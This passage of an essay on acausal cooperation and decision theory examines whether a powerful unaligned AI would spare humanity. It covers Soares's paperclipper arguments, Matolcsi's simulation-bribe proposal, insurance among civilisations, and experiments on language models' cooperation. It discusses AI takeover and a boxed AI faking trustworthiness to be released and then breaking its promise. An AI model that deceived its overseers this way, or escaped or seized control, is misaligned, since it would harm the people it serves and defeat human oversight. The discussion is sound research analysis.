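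In *acausal normalcy*, Critch puts more emphasis on consent. He asks readers to take time to consider whether they want such norms to affect their judgement at all, so that they can reject them. He expects civilisations to disagree internally about what the norms are. He thinks the norms are probably tolerant of civilisations that need time to decide what to endorse, because nearly everyone would prefer norms that newcomers can discover in the time they are expected to take. This is plausible because every civilisation must once have been a newcomer, though established ones no longer need the leniency.

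How lenient the others are affects what an agent should do now. If they punish honest mistakes, it has reason to be extremely cautious about anything that might offend them. If they distinguish mistakes from deliberate exploitation, it can mostly follow its own judgement and avoid obvious wrongs such as theft and deceit. This tolerance would not protect an agent that exploits others while claiming to be still working out the norms, if observers could see its motive.

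The observers might be closer than any alien. Bostrom counts simulators as members of the host, and they would be among the watchers Critch has in mind when he suggests that Earth may be a simulation or a vivarium. But it isn't obvious what behavior a watcher would reward. Someone simulating another world's history might want us to act as the people in that history did, even when they stole. The keeper of a vivarium might care more about how its inhabitants turn out, or might be studying what they do when they think nobody is watching.

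Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is being watched. It also thinks that a watcher, if there is one, has a 3 per cent chance of rewarding honesty and a 1 per cent chance of giving an equal reward for cheating. Honesty then improves the agent's chance of a reward by only 0.4 percentage points, so the reward would have to be worth more than 250 times what the agent gives up by being honest. A simulator might offer that much, for instance by continuing a person's life after death, which Bostrom thinks may well be possible. If the agent thought watchers were as likely to reward cheating as honesty, no reward of any size would give it a reason to be honest.

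Religions have long appealed to unseen observers to encourage good behaviour. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch suggests that part of this effect may come from reasoning about who the observers might be and what they would think, and that people can reason this way "without fear or worship".

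## The objection that powerful agents need not spare weak ones

An agent that cares only about its own goals treats others well when this affects how they treat it. A much weaker agent may have nothing to offer and no way to retaliate, so a stronger one seems to have no reason to leave it alone.

In 2022 Nate Soares, who had developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, argued that better decision theories don't protect the weak. He was answering people who hoped that a superintelligence indifferent to humans would still leave humanity a few stars, because agents with good decision theories cooperate. His example is a paperclipper, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It cooperates only when doing so produces more paperclips.

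### Cooperating with a rock

Soares begins with a variation on Newcomb's problem. In the standard version, a predictor puts $1 million in box A only if it expects the agent to leave box B behind, which holds $1,000. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes only box A, even if the predictor is just slightly better than chance. In Soares's version, an entity called Omicron fills box A no matter what it expects the agent to do. The same agent takes both boxes, because the contents no longer depend on its decision.

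For the same reason, it defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock cooperates either way, so defecting yields 5 instead of 3 with the payoffs used here. PrudentBot also defects against unconditional cooperators.

Soares allows an exception if the agent mostly meets opponents who care how it treats rocks. Suppose that a share *x* of its opponents cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock, and that the rest are rocks. An agent that cooperates with everyone gets 3. One that defects against rocks gets an average of 5(1 − *x*) + *x*, so it does worse only if more than half of its opponents care how it treats rocks.

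### Telling a faithful partner from a false one

Unlike rocks, humans could try to make their help conditional. Soares imagines someone who has a paperclipper locked in a box and offers to release it in exchange for half the reachable universe. Once it is free, nobody can force it to keep the deal, so the person has to judge beforehand whether it will.

Let *f* be the chance that the person releases a paperclipper that would keep its promise, and *t* the chance that they release one that wouldn't. After release, a faithful paperclipper keeps half the universe and a false one keeps all of it, so being faithful is better for the paperclipper only if *f*/2 > *t*. If the person releases faithful ones 90 per cent of the time, for example, being faithful is better only if they release false ones less than 45 per cent of the time. Someone who can't really see how the paperclipper thinks might guess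 that it is 50 per cent likely to keep its promise, and decide that an expected quarter of the universe is a good deal. That person releases both kinds equally often, so the paperclipper gets twice as much by breaking its promise.

The person's decision about a particular mind has to depend on what that mind would later do, so being generally good at telling kind minds from unkind ones isn't enough. A mind that would break the bargain also has a strong incentive to imitate one that would keep it. Soares adds that people who understood a mind well enough to verify such a bargain could probably build a mind that helped them without one. That point applies only to agents the weak side creates, since it can't design the aliens it meets.

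The weak side needs less discernment if it asks for less. If it asks for a share *s*, keeping the promise is better when *f*(1 − *s*) > *t*. When *s* is one part in a billion, *f* has to exceed *t* by only about one part in a billion. Soares considered a request for a single star system, by his estimate about 10^-24 of the reachable resources, and still expected the paperclipper to refuse. It could study the person's decision until it was almost certain that the person had looked in the wrong place. A probability of 10^-24 is about the chance of 80 coin tosses all landing heads, and he thinks a superintelligence with a star at stake could gather enough evidence to be that certain.

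### What sympathetic outsiders could pay

The weak might instead rely on third parties, since civilisations elsewhere might refuse to trade with an agent that had destroyed its makers. Soares replies that the influence of these civilisations depends on how much they would offer of whatever the strong agent wants. The paperclipper gains half the reachable universe by taking everything instead of half, and he doubts that all its possible trade with offended outsiders would be worth that much.

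He also doubts that many outsiders would be offended. He sees nothing especially virtuous in cooperating with someone who would cooperate regardless, and he thinks the way to avoid exploitation is to stop cooperating unconditionally. Outsiders who do care can support happy civilisations with fewer resources in places that friendly agents already control than by compensating a paperclipper for leaving room for one. They may also want many other things, such as giant gold obelisks, and have few resources for each.

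Soares does allow that the paperclipper might store records of the minds it destroyed, in case it later meets a civilisation willing to buy them and give those people somewhere to live. But their survival would then depend on the buyers' compassion and very little on the paperclipper's decision theory.

### The price of sparing the weak

Much of this depends on how large a sacrifice the strong agent has to make. Suppose that sparing the weak uses up a fraction *C* of the resources it could otherwise have, that somebody will reward it for this with probability *q*, and that the reward is worth *R* on the same scale. Sparing them is better for the strong agent when

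*q* × *R* > *C*.

Only rewards that it would lose by destroying the weak count towards *q*.

| What sparing the weak uses up | Reward | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the reachable resources | As much as the whole | 50% |
| Half the reachable resources | A tenth of the whole | No probability is enough |
| One part in 100 million | One part in a million | 1% |
| One part in a billion | One part in a million | 0.1% |
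| One part in a billion | One part in 10 billion | No probability is enough |

Soares's arguments are strong for the top two rows. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, agrees that nobody could offer a superintelligence enough in exchange for half the universe, and asks for one planet instead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, thought Soares had good arguments against large gifts but had written as though they also ruled out tiny ones.

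Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, had pressed the same point in comments on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He wanted Soares to say how many more resources an AI would get by killing people. Christiano thought an AI takeover had roughly a 50 per cent chance of killing billions, not 99 per cent. Elsewhere in the discussion, he estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to protect itself from humanity. With that protection, the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it would be much less than one in a billion. So a secure superintelligence would gain almost no safety by killing people, because they would pose almost no threat to it.

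Christiano thought the danger was greater before the stronger side was secure. A weaker AI might find that killing most people was the easiest way to win a conflict. Rapid industrial growth could also ruin the Earth's climate. An AI that avoided both might have to expand more slowly, and would lose far more than one planet's worth of resources through the delay.

Matolcsi estimates the loss from delay using a figure from the philosopher Toby Ord. Each year, cosmic expansion carries about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. If rival civilisations are also expanding, a year's delay might lose up to one part in 100 million. Oliver Habryka, who had questioned Critch's cosmic norms, added in the comments that a rival AI might be built on Earth during that year. Greenblatt agreed that with strong competition between AIs, an AI would have to give up much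 more to spare people.

A strong agent will also look for the least it can do to earn the reward. It might scan people's brains, clear the planet and revive them later, or keep the scans to sell. Matolcsi would therefore offer ten planets for leaving people alone on Earth but only two for running copies of them on a computer.

### A reward from outside the simulation

Matolcsi proposes that people who succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their values should spend a small part of their resources on many simulations of worlds where people are about to build advanced AI. If an AI took over one of these simulated worlds but left its people alive and free, the simulators would give that AI ten real planets.

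An AI that has just taken over can't tell whether its world is real. Sparing people would earn it ten planets if it is in a simulation of this kind, and lose it one planet if its world is real. If it thinks the chance of being in the simulation is *s*, sparing people gains it an expected 10*s* planets and loses it an expected 1 − *s*, so it should spare them when *s* is above 1/11. It must also commit to keep sparing them before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real, because an AI that waited and learned that it was would have no reason to give up the planet.

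Matolcsi tries to keep this an offer rather than a threat, partly because some agents may refuse to give in to threats. An AI that turns down the offer isn't tortured, and the worst it can normally expect is to go on running on an ordinary server.

Soares objected that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that cares about paperclips throughout reality. Such an AI would simply compare what it loses where it wins with what people would pay it where they win. Suppose people win in a share *w* of all outcomes and pay out a fraction *y* of their resources, while sparing people uses up a fraction *C* of the AI's. The AI comes out ahead if

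*w* × *y* > (1 − *w*) × *C*.

If *C* is one part in 100 million and *y* is one part in 10 million, *w* again has to be above 1/11. With the same *C*, if people win in only one outcome in a million, they have to give up about 1 per cent of everything they own. If the AI has to give up half its resources, no amount from people is enough unless they win in more than a third of outcomes.

Soares thinks *w* could be extremely small. Being unsure whether people will build a safe AI doesn't mean that half of all quantum branches starting from today end well, because the outcome may already be settled. If success from here would take winning 75 coin tosses in a row, the survivors couldn't get even one star for people in the other branches by trading everything they owned.

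Matolcsi answers that the winners offering compensation could be any civilisation similar enough to make the same kind of plan, not only those in branches that split off today. Soares accepted that branches that split off 50 years ago would have very different people and much better odds. But the further back the split, the more doomed worlds the winners would have to rescue, and the less they might care about any particular one.

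Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter on Matolcsi's essay, pointed out that after winning, the AI could run its own simulations in which ruthless AIs prosper, and it would have far more resources for this than the few worlds where people won. Matolcsi thinks the rewards would take much more resources than the simulations. An AI that values every planet equally wouldn't give up ten planets to gain one, whereas many people would give up that many to save the Earth, so people could offer larger rewards than the AI would.

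Soares also doubted that the winners could work out what to give the AIs in return, since one AI might want paperclips and another gold obelisks. Matolcsi proposed that each winner pick a goal at random, in proportion to how often it arises. If a thousand goals are equally common, each AI has one chance in a thousand that a given winner will pick its goal, but there are also a thousand times fewer AIs with that goal to reward. Soares first replied that nobody could estimate these proportions accurately enough, but conceded the point after the two discussed it privately.

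He still thinks it is more realistic to imagine the AI selling its captives to other civilisations in its own universe. Some buyers would treat the captives as they wish to be treated, but others would have other purposes. He now accepts that more than a negligible share of buyers would act on something like a contract.

The winners also might not keep their promise. Wei Dai compared a promise made now to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thinks an adult might well honour the vow if it took only one part in 100 million of the fortune. But he worries that once he and his friends were safe, he might decide that using the promised planets in other ways would do more good. An AI can still act on a doubtful promise if the reward is large enough. But Matolcsi admits that if the AI dismissed the whole idea of simulators, it would have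 no reason to spare anyone.

### Insurance before anyone knows their rank

The winners would have a stronger motive if they had once needed the same protection. Greenblatt suggests that civilisations could in effect insure one another before they know how capable they are. In his example, three planets each have an independent 50 per cent chance of losing control to a hostile AI, and each would give up to a thousandth of its future resources to avoid extinction. If every winner gives resources to the AIs on the losing planets in exchange for sparing the inhabitants, everybody survives unless all three planets lose. Each planet's chance of survival rises from 50 to 87.5 per cent.

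No formal agreement is needed. A civilisation that wins only has to be updateless, like the player at the front of Oesterheld's line, and make the concessions it would have wanted winners to make when it did not yet know whether it would win.

Soares replied that nobody shares a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who has a large tumour. Likewise, competent civilisations can see that they are competent and would rather insure with one another. Greenblatt answered that the smoker could have joined the pool at the age of ten. Soares found this suspicious, because competent civilisations would have to judge the deal while ignoring evidence of their own competence.

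James Faville, another commenter, thought this might be less of a problem than it looks. The party providing the insurance would be a civilisation's far more capable successor, which could set aside a fact about its ancestors' chances without badly impairing its reasoning. Faville guessed that if humanity lost control of AI and no less demanding measure saved it, some insurance of this kind would have about a 30 per cent chance of doing so.

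The pool is also of little use if its members all fail together. In the three-planet example, if the problem were either easy enough for everyone or too hard for everyone, each planet would still have only a 50 per cent chance. Greenblatt expects more variety than that, and thinks that more than one civilisation in a thousand would keep control even in the worst tenth of cases. Each of these might then have to rescue 999 others. That would take about a millionth of its resources if each rescue took a billionth, but about 500 universes if each took half a universe.

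A strong agent may want insurance too, because it could later meet someone stronger. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of meeting an agent that would take everything from it if it had destroyed weaker beings, but leave it alone if it had spared them. It should give up as much as 1 per cent of its resources to spare them, which is 10 million times one part in a billion. The argument fails if the stronger agent takes everything from everyone. An agent that knows nobody is above it has no such reason to be merciful. If the next strongest agent expects no mercy from it however it behaves, that agent loses its reason to be merciful too, and this can continue down the ranking. Insurance therefore works best among agents that can't be sure they are the strongest.

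### Grass, crows and horses

Agents that want this protection may still not extend it to agents much weaker than themselves. People mow grass without asking its permission, and most would see no contradiction in expecting aliens to ask before landing on Earth. Grass can't make a promise, hold a grudge or join an insurance pool. Equals and near-equals have many reasons to agree on norms for how they treat one another, but those norms could exclude everything weaker. A superintelligence might count people among the excluded.

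Animals are a more uncomfortable case, because they clearly have something to lose. The commenter TsviBT argued that if an AI should be kind to people in case their descendants are simulating it, people should be kind to crows for the same reason. Crows might have developed a civilisation in some other history, and might now be simulating humans to see how they treat birds. Intelligent life could have arisen from many animal lineages, some long before humans, so together they might control far more of the possible worlds than humans do.

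Matolcsi thinks this gives people a little extra reason to treat animals well, but a weaker one than the AI has for sparing humans. He doesn't expect the heirs of crows to care much about crow-level relatives, just as people don't care much more about baboons than about hippos. But some of the people deciding whether to reward a merciful AI might remember being afraid that an AI would kill their families. This stronger reason applies only to sparing beings whose rescuers can remember being weak.

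Kosoy had already suggested that the way humans treat animals might count against them with other civilisations. This treatment is also evidence of how strong agents behave when they expect no reward. People raise and kill billions of animals for food, though many people feel some sympathy for animals. But for most people, giving up meat is a much larger sacrifice than giving up a billionth of their wealth, so their behaviour doesn't show that they would refuse the smaller sacrifice.

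In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts that plenty of horses are still around after losing most of their economic use, and says this is because some people like them. An AI would likewise spare people if it liked having them around more than whatever else it could make from the same matter, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build such an AI.

### Kindness and cooperation with the powerful

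Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclipper) distinguishes this kind of liking from an agent's reasons for getting on with its rivals. Carlsmith thinks a nice agent gives what others want some weight for its own sake. If aliens don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, whether or not they can do anything in return. The agent doesn't have to adopt others' goals or help sadists get what they want.

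Carlsmith cites an interview in which Yudkowsky asks the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens whose society he dislikes. Yudkowsky accepts that Fridman, being nice, wouldn't slaughter them all to escape, even though he could. A love of good outcomes isn't enough to explain this restraint. A utilitarian who wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible might, in theory, replace the aliens with something that used their atoms more efficiently.

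Tolerance and respect for boundaries also have practical benefits, such as wasting fewer resources on conflict. Carlsmith notes that these benefits often depend on the parties having broadly comparable power. He thinks humans and AIs may well pass through stages when neither side can be sure of dominating the other, and that fair terms could then give AIs a reason to work with people. A superintelligence that could be sure of dominating humans would need some other reason to work with them.

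Niceness can be added to the test. If the strong agent values the survival of the weak as much as it values a fraction *K* of its resources, it spares them when

*q* × *R* + *K* > *C*.

If *C* is one part in a billion, a *K* of two parts in a billion is enough for an agent to spare the weak, even if nobody is watching or will ever reward it. Christiano's hope rests on kindness of roughly this size, enough for a trivial effort but not for a large sacrifice. If *C* is one half, the agent would have to care about the weak roughly as much as everything else it wants combined.

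An agent with no kindness has only strategic reasons to spare weaker agents. It may keep every promise to a civilisation as strong as itself and still clear a planet of its inhabitants when it is sure that no one whose cooperation it values will object.

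## Whether distant agents decide alike, and whether that is a reason to cooperate

An agent may have a reason to cooperate even when nobody within reach will object to what it does, if its choice is linked to choices made far away. Both ECL and the idea that civilisations can insure one another without making contact depend on such links. But a link that the agent doesn't cause might not be a reason to do anything, or might be too weak a reason to matter.

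### The case for ignoring the link

Suppose a civilisation beyond the reach of any signal has already decided whether to help us. Imagine a friend who has seen its decision and wants us to do well. Defecting leaves us better off whichever decision the friend saw, so the friend would advise us to defect. A causal decision theorist thinks it would be strange to ignore this advice merely because we can't hear it.

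Causal theorists add that an act can be evidence of a good outcome without causing it. Their usual example is a gene that causes both lung cancer and a taste for smoking, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Quitting is evidence that a smoker lacks the gene, but it doesn't remove the gene. On this view, people make the same mistake if they give up a benefit because doing so suggests that aliens are generous.

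Critics ask why causal theorists, if they are rational, end up poorer than cooperators in dilemmas against copies. The usual reply is that the cooperators faced more cooperative opponents. Each cooperator would have gotten 5 instead of 3 by defecting against the opponent it actually faced.

### Evidential and functional replies

An evidential decision theorist objects that the agent's own choice affects how likely it is that the friend saw cooperation. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has an example in which ignoring this loses money. You must choose between two bets on whether the past was such as to cause you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if it was and loses $1 if it wasn't. Bet 2 wins $1 if it was and loses $10 if it wasn't. Bet 1 is $9 better either way, and you can't change the past, so causal decision theory seems to recommend it. But everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1, and everyone who takes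 Bet 2 wins $1. Some philosophers question whether this is a genuine decision problem.

Evidential theorists also have an answer to the smoking example. A smoker who notices the craving already has the bad news and learns nothing more from deciding to smoke. But the same reasoning can weaken the case for cooperation. An agent that has examined its own inclinations thoroughly may already know what they suggest about similar agents, and may then learn little more from its final choice.

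Functional decision theory counts a link between two decisions only if both depend on the same reasoning. XOR blackmail, a case in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, distinguishes this theory from evidential decision theory. A perfect predictor sends an agent a letter demanding $100 million in only two situations: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. A scandal would cost the agent $150 million. An evidential agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal.

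However, paying only makes the agent worth blackmailing and doesn't prevent scandals. If the chance of a scandal is 1 per cent, agents that would pay lose $100.5 million on average, and agents that would refuse lose $1.5 million on average. A functional agent therefore refuses, and so does a causal one.

Distant civilisations' choices could be correlated with ours even if they don't reason as we do. Suppose that species descended from social animals tend to cooperate, whatever arguments they have heard. Our cooperation would then be evidence of our ancestry, which we already know. This correlation would give neither a functional agent nor a well-informed evidential agent a reason to cooperate.

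### Choosing a policy in advance

An evidential agent that chose its policy before any letter arrived would also refuse to pay, since refusing then goes with the smaller expected loss. Causal agents can gain by choosing early too. Suppose a program knows that somebody will copy it tomorrow and make it play against the copy. If it rewrites itself today so that both versions will cooperate, it gets 3 instead of 1. The rewrite causes the copy to cooperate, so a causal theorist has no objection.

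But a causal agent has no such reason to make itself cooperate with strangers. A civilisation that arose independently isn't a copy of the rewritten program and hasn't read it. The causal agent would therefore make itself cooperate with later copies of itself and with anyone who will inspect it, and defect against everyone else. Choosing early leads to cooperation with isolated strangers only if the agent already accepts non-causal links.

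If an agent that does accept them chooses its policy in advance, it can keep cooperating even after it learns that it is at the front of Oesterheld's line or that the distant agents have already acted. But this requires it to set aside some of what it knows, and there is no agreement on how much. An agent that set aside everything would have to make sacrifices for the sake of positions it might have occupied but knows it doesn't.

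### The evidentialist's wager

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruistic agent who is unsure which decision theory is right should usually follow evidential decision theory, even if it thinks causal decision theory is much more likely to be correct.

Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine instead of money. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and is empty otherwise.

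| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | 10 lives | 0 lives |
| Take both boxes | 11 lives | 1 life |

On the causal view, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only box B. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an evidential theorist expects to save 9.9 lives by taking only box B and 1.1 by taking both. The difference is 8.8 lives, so more is at stake if the evidential theory is right. An agent with only 1 per cent confidence in that theory should still take both boxes, because 1 per cent of 8.8 lives is much less than 99 per cent of one life.

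Distant agents change this result. Suppose others elsewhere face the same choice, and the agent's decision to take only box B is evidence that each of them is 1 percentage point more likely to do the same. Each of them adds 1 per cent of 8.8 lives to the evidential stakes. The causal stakes remain one life, because the agent doesn't affect any of these people. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that 1,025 such agents are enough to make taking only box B the better choice, even at 1 per cent confidence.

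The wager works only for agents that value the same results wherever they occur. These include altruists and would also include a paperclipper that wants paperclips anywhere in the universe. Someone who wanted the ten doses only for their own family would gain nothing from cures in other galaxies, so distant agents wouldn't raise their stakes.

It also doesn't show that the evidential theory favours helping strangers. In the earlier example, helping used up 1 unit and became worthwhile for an evidential agent with more than 10,000 potential helpers. An agent with 1 per cent confidence in the theory would need more than a million. A large universe could easily contain that many, but the agent would still have to weigh its influence on them against its influence on those who share its values, as in Treutlein's model.

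### Objections to the wager

MacAskill and colleagues argue that an agent should hedge between decision theories instead of following the one it finds most convincing. They ask the reader to imagine a book from the year 10,000 that conclusively settles the dispute and costs $5 to read. By either theory alone, the agent shouldn't pay, because paying $5 and then making the right choice is worse than making the right choice for free. Yet refusing to pay seems reckless when several lives are at stake. They also report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake according to the evidential theory.

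These examples make hedging plausible but don't show how to do it. An agent unsure about decision theories should presumably also be unsure about rules for handling that uncertainty, and about rules for choosing among those rules. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume it is solvable.

Another worry is that comparing the two theories in lives saved favours the evidential one from the start. They reply that the theories differ over probabilities, not over how good a saved life is, and that their scale sometimes favours the causal side. Suppose box A holds $10,000 for charity, and box B holds $20,000 if the same 99 per cent reliable predictor expected the agent to take only box B. An evil twin, whose choice always matches the agent's, faces the same problem with half the money and gives it to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The causal stakes between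 taking both boxes and taking only box B stay at $10,000, but the evidential stakes fall from $9,600 to $4,800 because the twin's matching choice cancels half the expected gain.

Some distant agents might also tend to do the opposite of what the agent does. If they were exactly as numerous as the similar agents, and their choices were as strongly linked to the agent's, the two groups would cancel out. MacAskill and colleagues think an exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence, and that an agent with no reason to think itself special should expect more agents like it than unlike it. If opposites did predominate, an agent following the evidential theory should take both boxes. Their answer is fair for agents known to reason similarly, but it gives less guidance about minds whose reasoning nobody understands.

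An infinite universe makes the wager look stronger but also less believable. The number of lives saved is infinite whether everyone takes one box or two, so ordinary arithmetic can't rank the results. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing larger and larger regions centred on the agent. The evidential stakes then grow without limit, so any confidence above zero is enough for the wager to work. But this method can change its ranking when the same people, with the same welfare, are in different places. An agent might also distrust a rule under which a theory determines the choice whether its chance of being right is one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

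### Copies, near-copies and strangers

Even if a correlation between two agents' decisions can be a reason to cooperate when neither decision affects the other, most agents are not copies of one another, and even exact copies can choose differently when chance is involved. Suppose a program simulates a coin toss to decide whether to cooperate, and its copy does the same with a separate toss. Each has a 50 per cent chance of cooperating, but they make different choices half the time.

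For near-copies, the agent can ask how likely it is that the two decisions are linked at all. The *Appendix* to an essay called *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* works this out. Let α be the chance that the other player is certain to choose as the agent does, and Γ the chance that it cooperates if there is no such link. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an evidential agent should cooperate when

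α > (1 + Γ)/(3 + Γ).

The threshold is 1/3 if an unlinked partner always defects and 1/2 if it always cooperates. If an unlinked partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the threshold is 3/7, so the choices match 5/7 of the time, as in the earlier calculation. Unlinked cooperators raise the threshold because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but 1 against a defector. If the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, defecting gains 1 point against either, and the threshold is always 1/3.

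Strangers might be linked because they found the same solution to the same problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a general reason to expect some connection. It studies an idealised agent that considers every computable universe and gives simpler ones more weight. A universe whose inhabitants share parts of their reasoning has a shorter description than one in which every mind must be described separately. The agent must therefore start out believing that its own behaviour carries at least some information about its surroundings, which may include other agents.

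The proof doesn't establish how much information this is, and it could be a tiny amount. The information might concern how other agents do arithmetic or move about, or it might even suggest that they do the opposite of what this one does. ECL needs a much more specific link, that other agents cooperate when this one does, and the proof doesn't establish that.

### How thinking about it can weaken the link

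An agent that cooperates because of an argument about superrationality gets evidence mainly about others who have considered that argument. Its decision is weak evidence about a civilisation that has never considered it and acts from habit or fear of its neighbours. Suppose an agent needs 10,000 potential helpers, but only one civilisation in a thousand has thought about superrationality. If the agent's choice is unrelated to what the rest do, it needs 10 million civilisations. Choices may be more closely linked among those that have thought about superrationality, which would lower that number, but nobody knows whether the links are strong enough to offset the thousandfold increase.

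The agent can't avoid this by ignoring the argument, because deciding to ignore it already makes the agent different from those who never heard it. The agent might do better to consider a broad habit, such as keeping promises, that many other agents could have for various reasons. But the more it keeps the habit because of superrationality, the less evidence its choice provides about agents who keep it for other reasons.

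One agent's decision can also be evidence about another's without the reverse being true. A human's decision might be evidence about what a distant superintelligence will do, while the superintelligence has already worked out what humans do and learns nothing about them from its own choice. It then has no evidential reason to help humans in return, unless it follows a policy it would have chosen before it knew what they do.

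### People who don't know what the other player did

In *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested how much knowing another player's choice matters to people. Eighty Princeton students played one-off games on a computer for money, each time supposedly against a different person. The games included prisoner's dilemmas in which the student knew that the other player had defected, knew that the other player had cooperated, or didn't know which.

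| What the student knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player defected | 3% |
| The other player cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other's choice | 37% |

In about a quarter of the sets of three, the same student defected when told that the other player had cooperated and when told that the other player had defected, but cooperated when the choice was unknown. The causal theorist's friend would have advised against that cooperation. Evidential players would also be expected to choose this way, because they have a reason to cooperate only while their own choice is evidence about the other player's. In a typical game, each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 85 and the cooperator got 25. An evidential player should cooperate in that game if the two choices match more than about 57 per cent of the time.

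Shafir and Tversky called the students' behaviour quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence the other player, although they know it can't. They didn't conclude that the students had found a good argument. They also suggested that uncertainty keeps people from thinking through each of the other player's possible choices separately. Most students defected even when they didn't know the other's choice. The experiment shows that some humans are inclined to cooperate under this kind of uncertainty, but not why, and it gives no direct evidence about other species.

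### What evolution might favour

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull offer an explanation that doesn't depend on human psychology. In *Homo Moralis* (2013), they ask which preferences survive when individuals meet in pairs, can't see each other's preferences, and leave more descendants if they do well. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the payoff from choosing *x* when one's partner chooses *y*. They consider individuals who maximise

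(1 − κ) × π(*x*, *y*) + κ × π(*x*, *x*).

The first part is ordinary self-interest. The second is what the individual would get if its partner made the same choice, much as Kant asked people to act on rules that everyone could follow. The weight on this Kantian part is κ, a number between 0 and 1.

Alger and Weibull found that evolution favours a κ equal to σ, the probability that a rare type meets its own kind minus the probability that others meet it. If individuals meet at random, σ is 0 and selfishness is stable. Between siblings σ is one-half, because a sibling has an even chance of having inherited the same rare trait. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an individual cooperates with a defector if its κ is above one-third and with a cooperator if its κ is above one-half.

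These are the same limits as in the *Appendix*, and the two formulas match exactly if κ replaces α. Evolution can therefore produce creatures that behave as though their partners' choices were linked to their own, even if they have no theory about such links. This happens because cooperative mutants tend to meet other cooperative mutants.

The result could hold for aliens as well as humans, since it requires only inheritance, competition and a tendency for similar individuals to meet. Many species probably live near their relatives. But the model only explains why they would cooperate with those they meet. Civilisations that never interact don't affect one another's reproduction, so nothing in the model favours extending the Kantian part to distant civilisations. Aliens might still do so by habit, or they might learn to reserve it for neighbours. Designed minds might not have it at all.

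### Language models that think they face similar minds

Researchers can run experiments on language models that would be hard to run on people, such as varying how similar a player believes its partner to be. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told each model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and collected ten answers at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected.

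Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent, often because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but never at 100 per cent. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

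The models' written reasoning suggests that most of the cooperators were trying to maximise their own points. If the similarity percentage is the chance that the partner follows the player's choice, and the partner otherwise defects, cooperating earns more points on average above 50 per cent. Kundu and colleagues then made cooperation more valuable to the partner, which lowered this threshold to 20 per cent or less. Three of the five models they retested cooperated almost every time once similarity reached a level between 10 and 30 per cent.

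Some of this cooperation had little to do with real similarity. When the score supposedly came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, only two of the five models recognised that it was meaningless, and even those two cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time when the score was 100 per cent. One model, Gemma, stopped cooperating when the prompt described the players as partly "different" instead of partly "similar", unless the difference was zero. An agent that responds to a label like this could be easy to exploit, and two such agents might cooperate without reasoning alike.

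Kundu and colleagues cite a related experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), in which cooperation depended on whether models expected to share their partner's reasoning, not on whether the partner was the same model. Functional decision theory would draw the same distinction.

Models are also more alike in some respects than in others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models from seven companies in 38 games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, some models defected throughout, some cooperated to the end, and others cooperated until the last round, when they could defect without retaliation. If systems that learned from much of the same human writing disagree this much about cooperation, we should be careful about assuming that alien minds will agree.

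### Do better reasoners agree?

Distant agents would be more likely to decide alike if intelligence led them to the same decision theory. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of Newcomb-like problems, with questions about what each theory recommends and what the model answering would do itself. Models that understood the theories better also tended to prefer the evidential answer to the causal one. Anthropic repeated the test on its newer models in 2026 and got the same result. It also found that models understood the theories better and agreed more with evidential theory when they used more computation to answer.

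The models may actually be leaning towards functional decision theory, which agrees with the evidential theory on most of the questions. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that this theory agreed with the evidential one, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12, it thought the functional theory agreed with the causal one rather than the evidential one, and it gave the functional answer 10 times.

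The scores are somewhat noisy. Cooper sorted the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer and set aside 16 that mixed in other matters, such as whether an argument for one theory is sound. These questions probably make the model look less evidential than it is.

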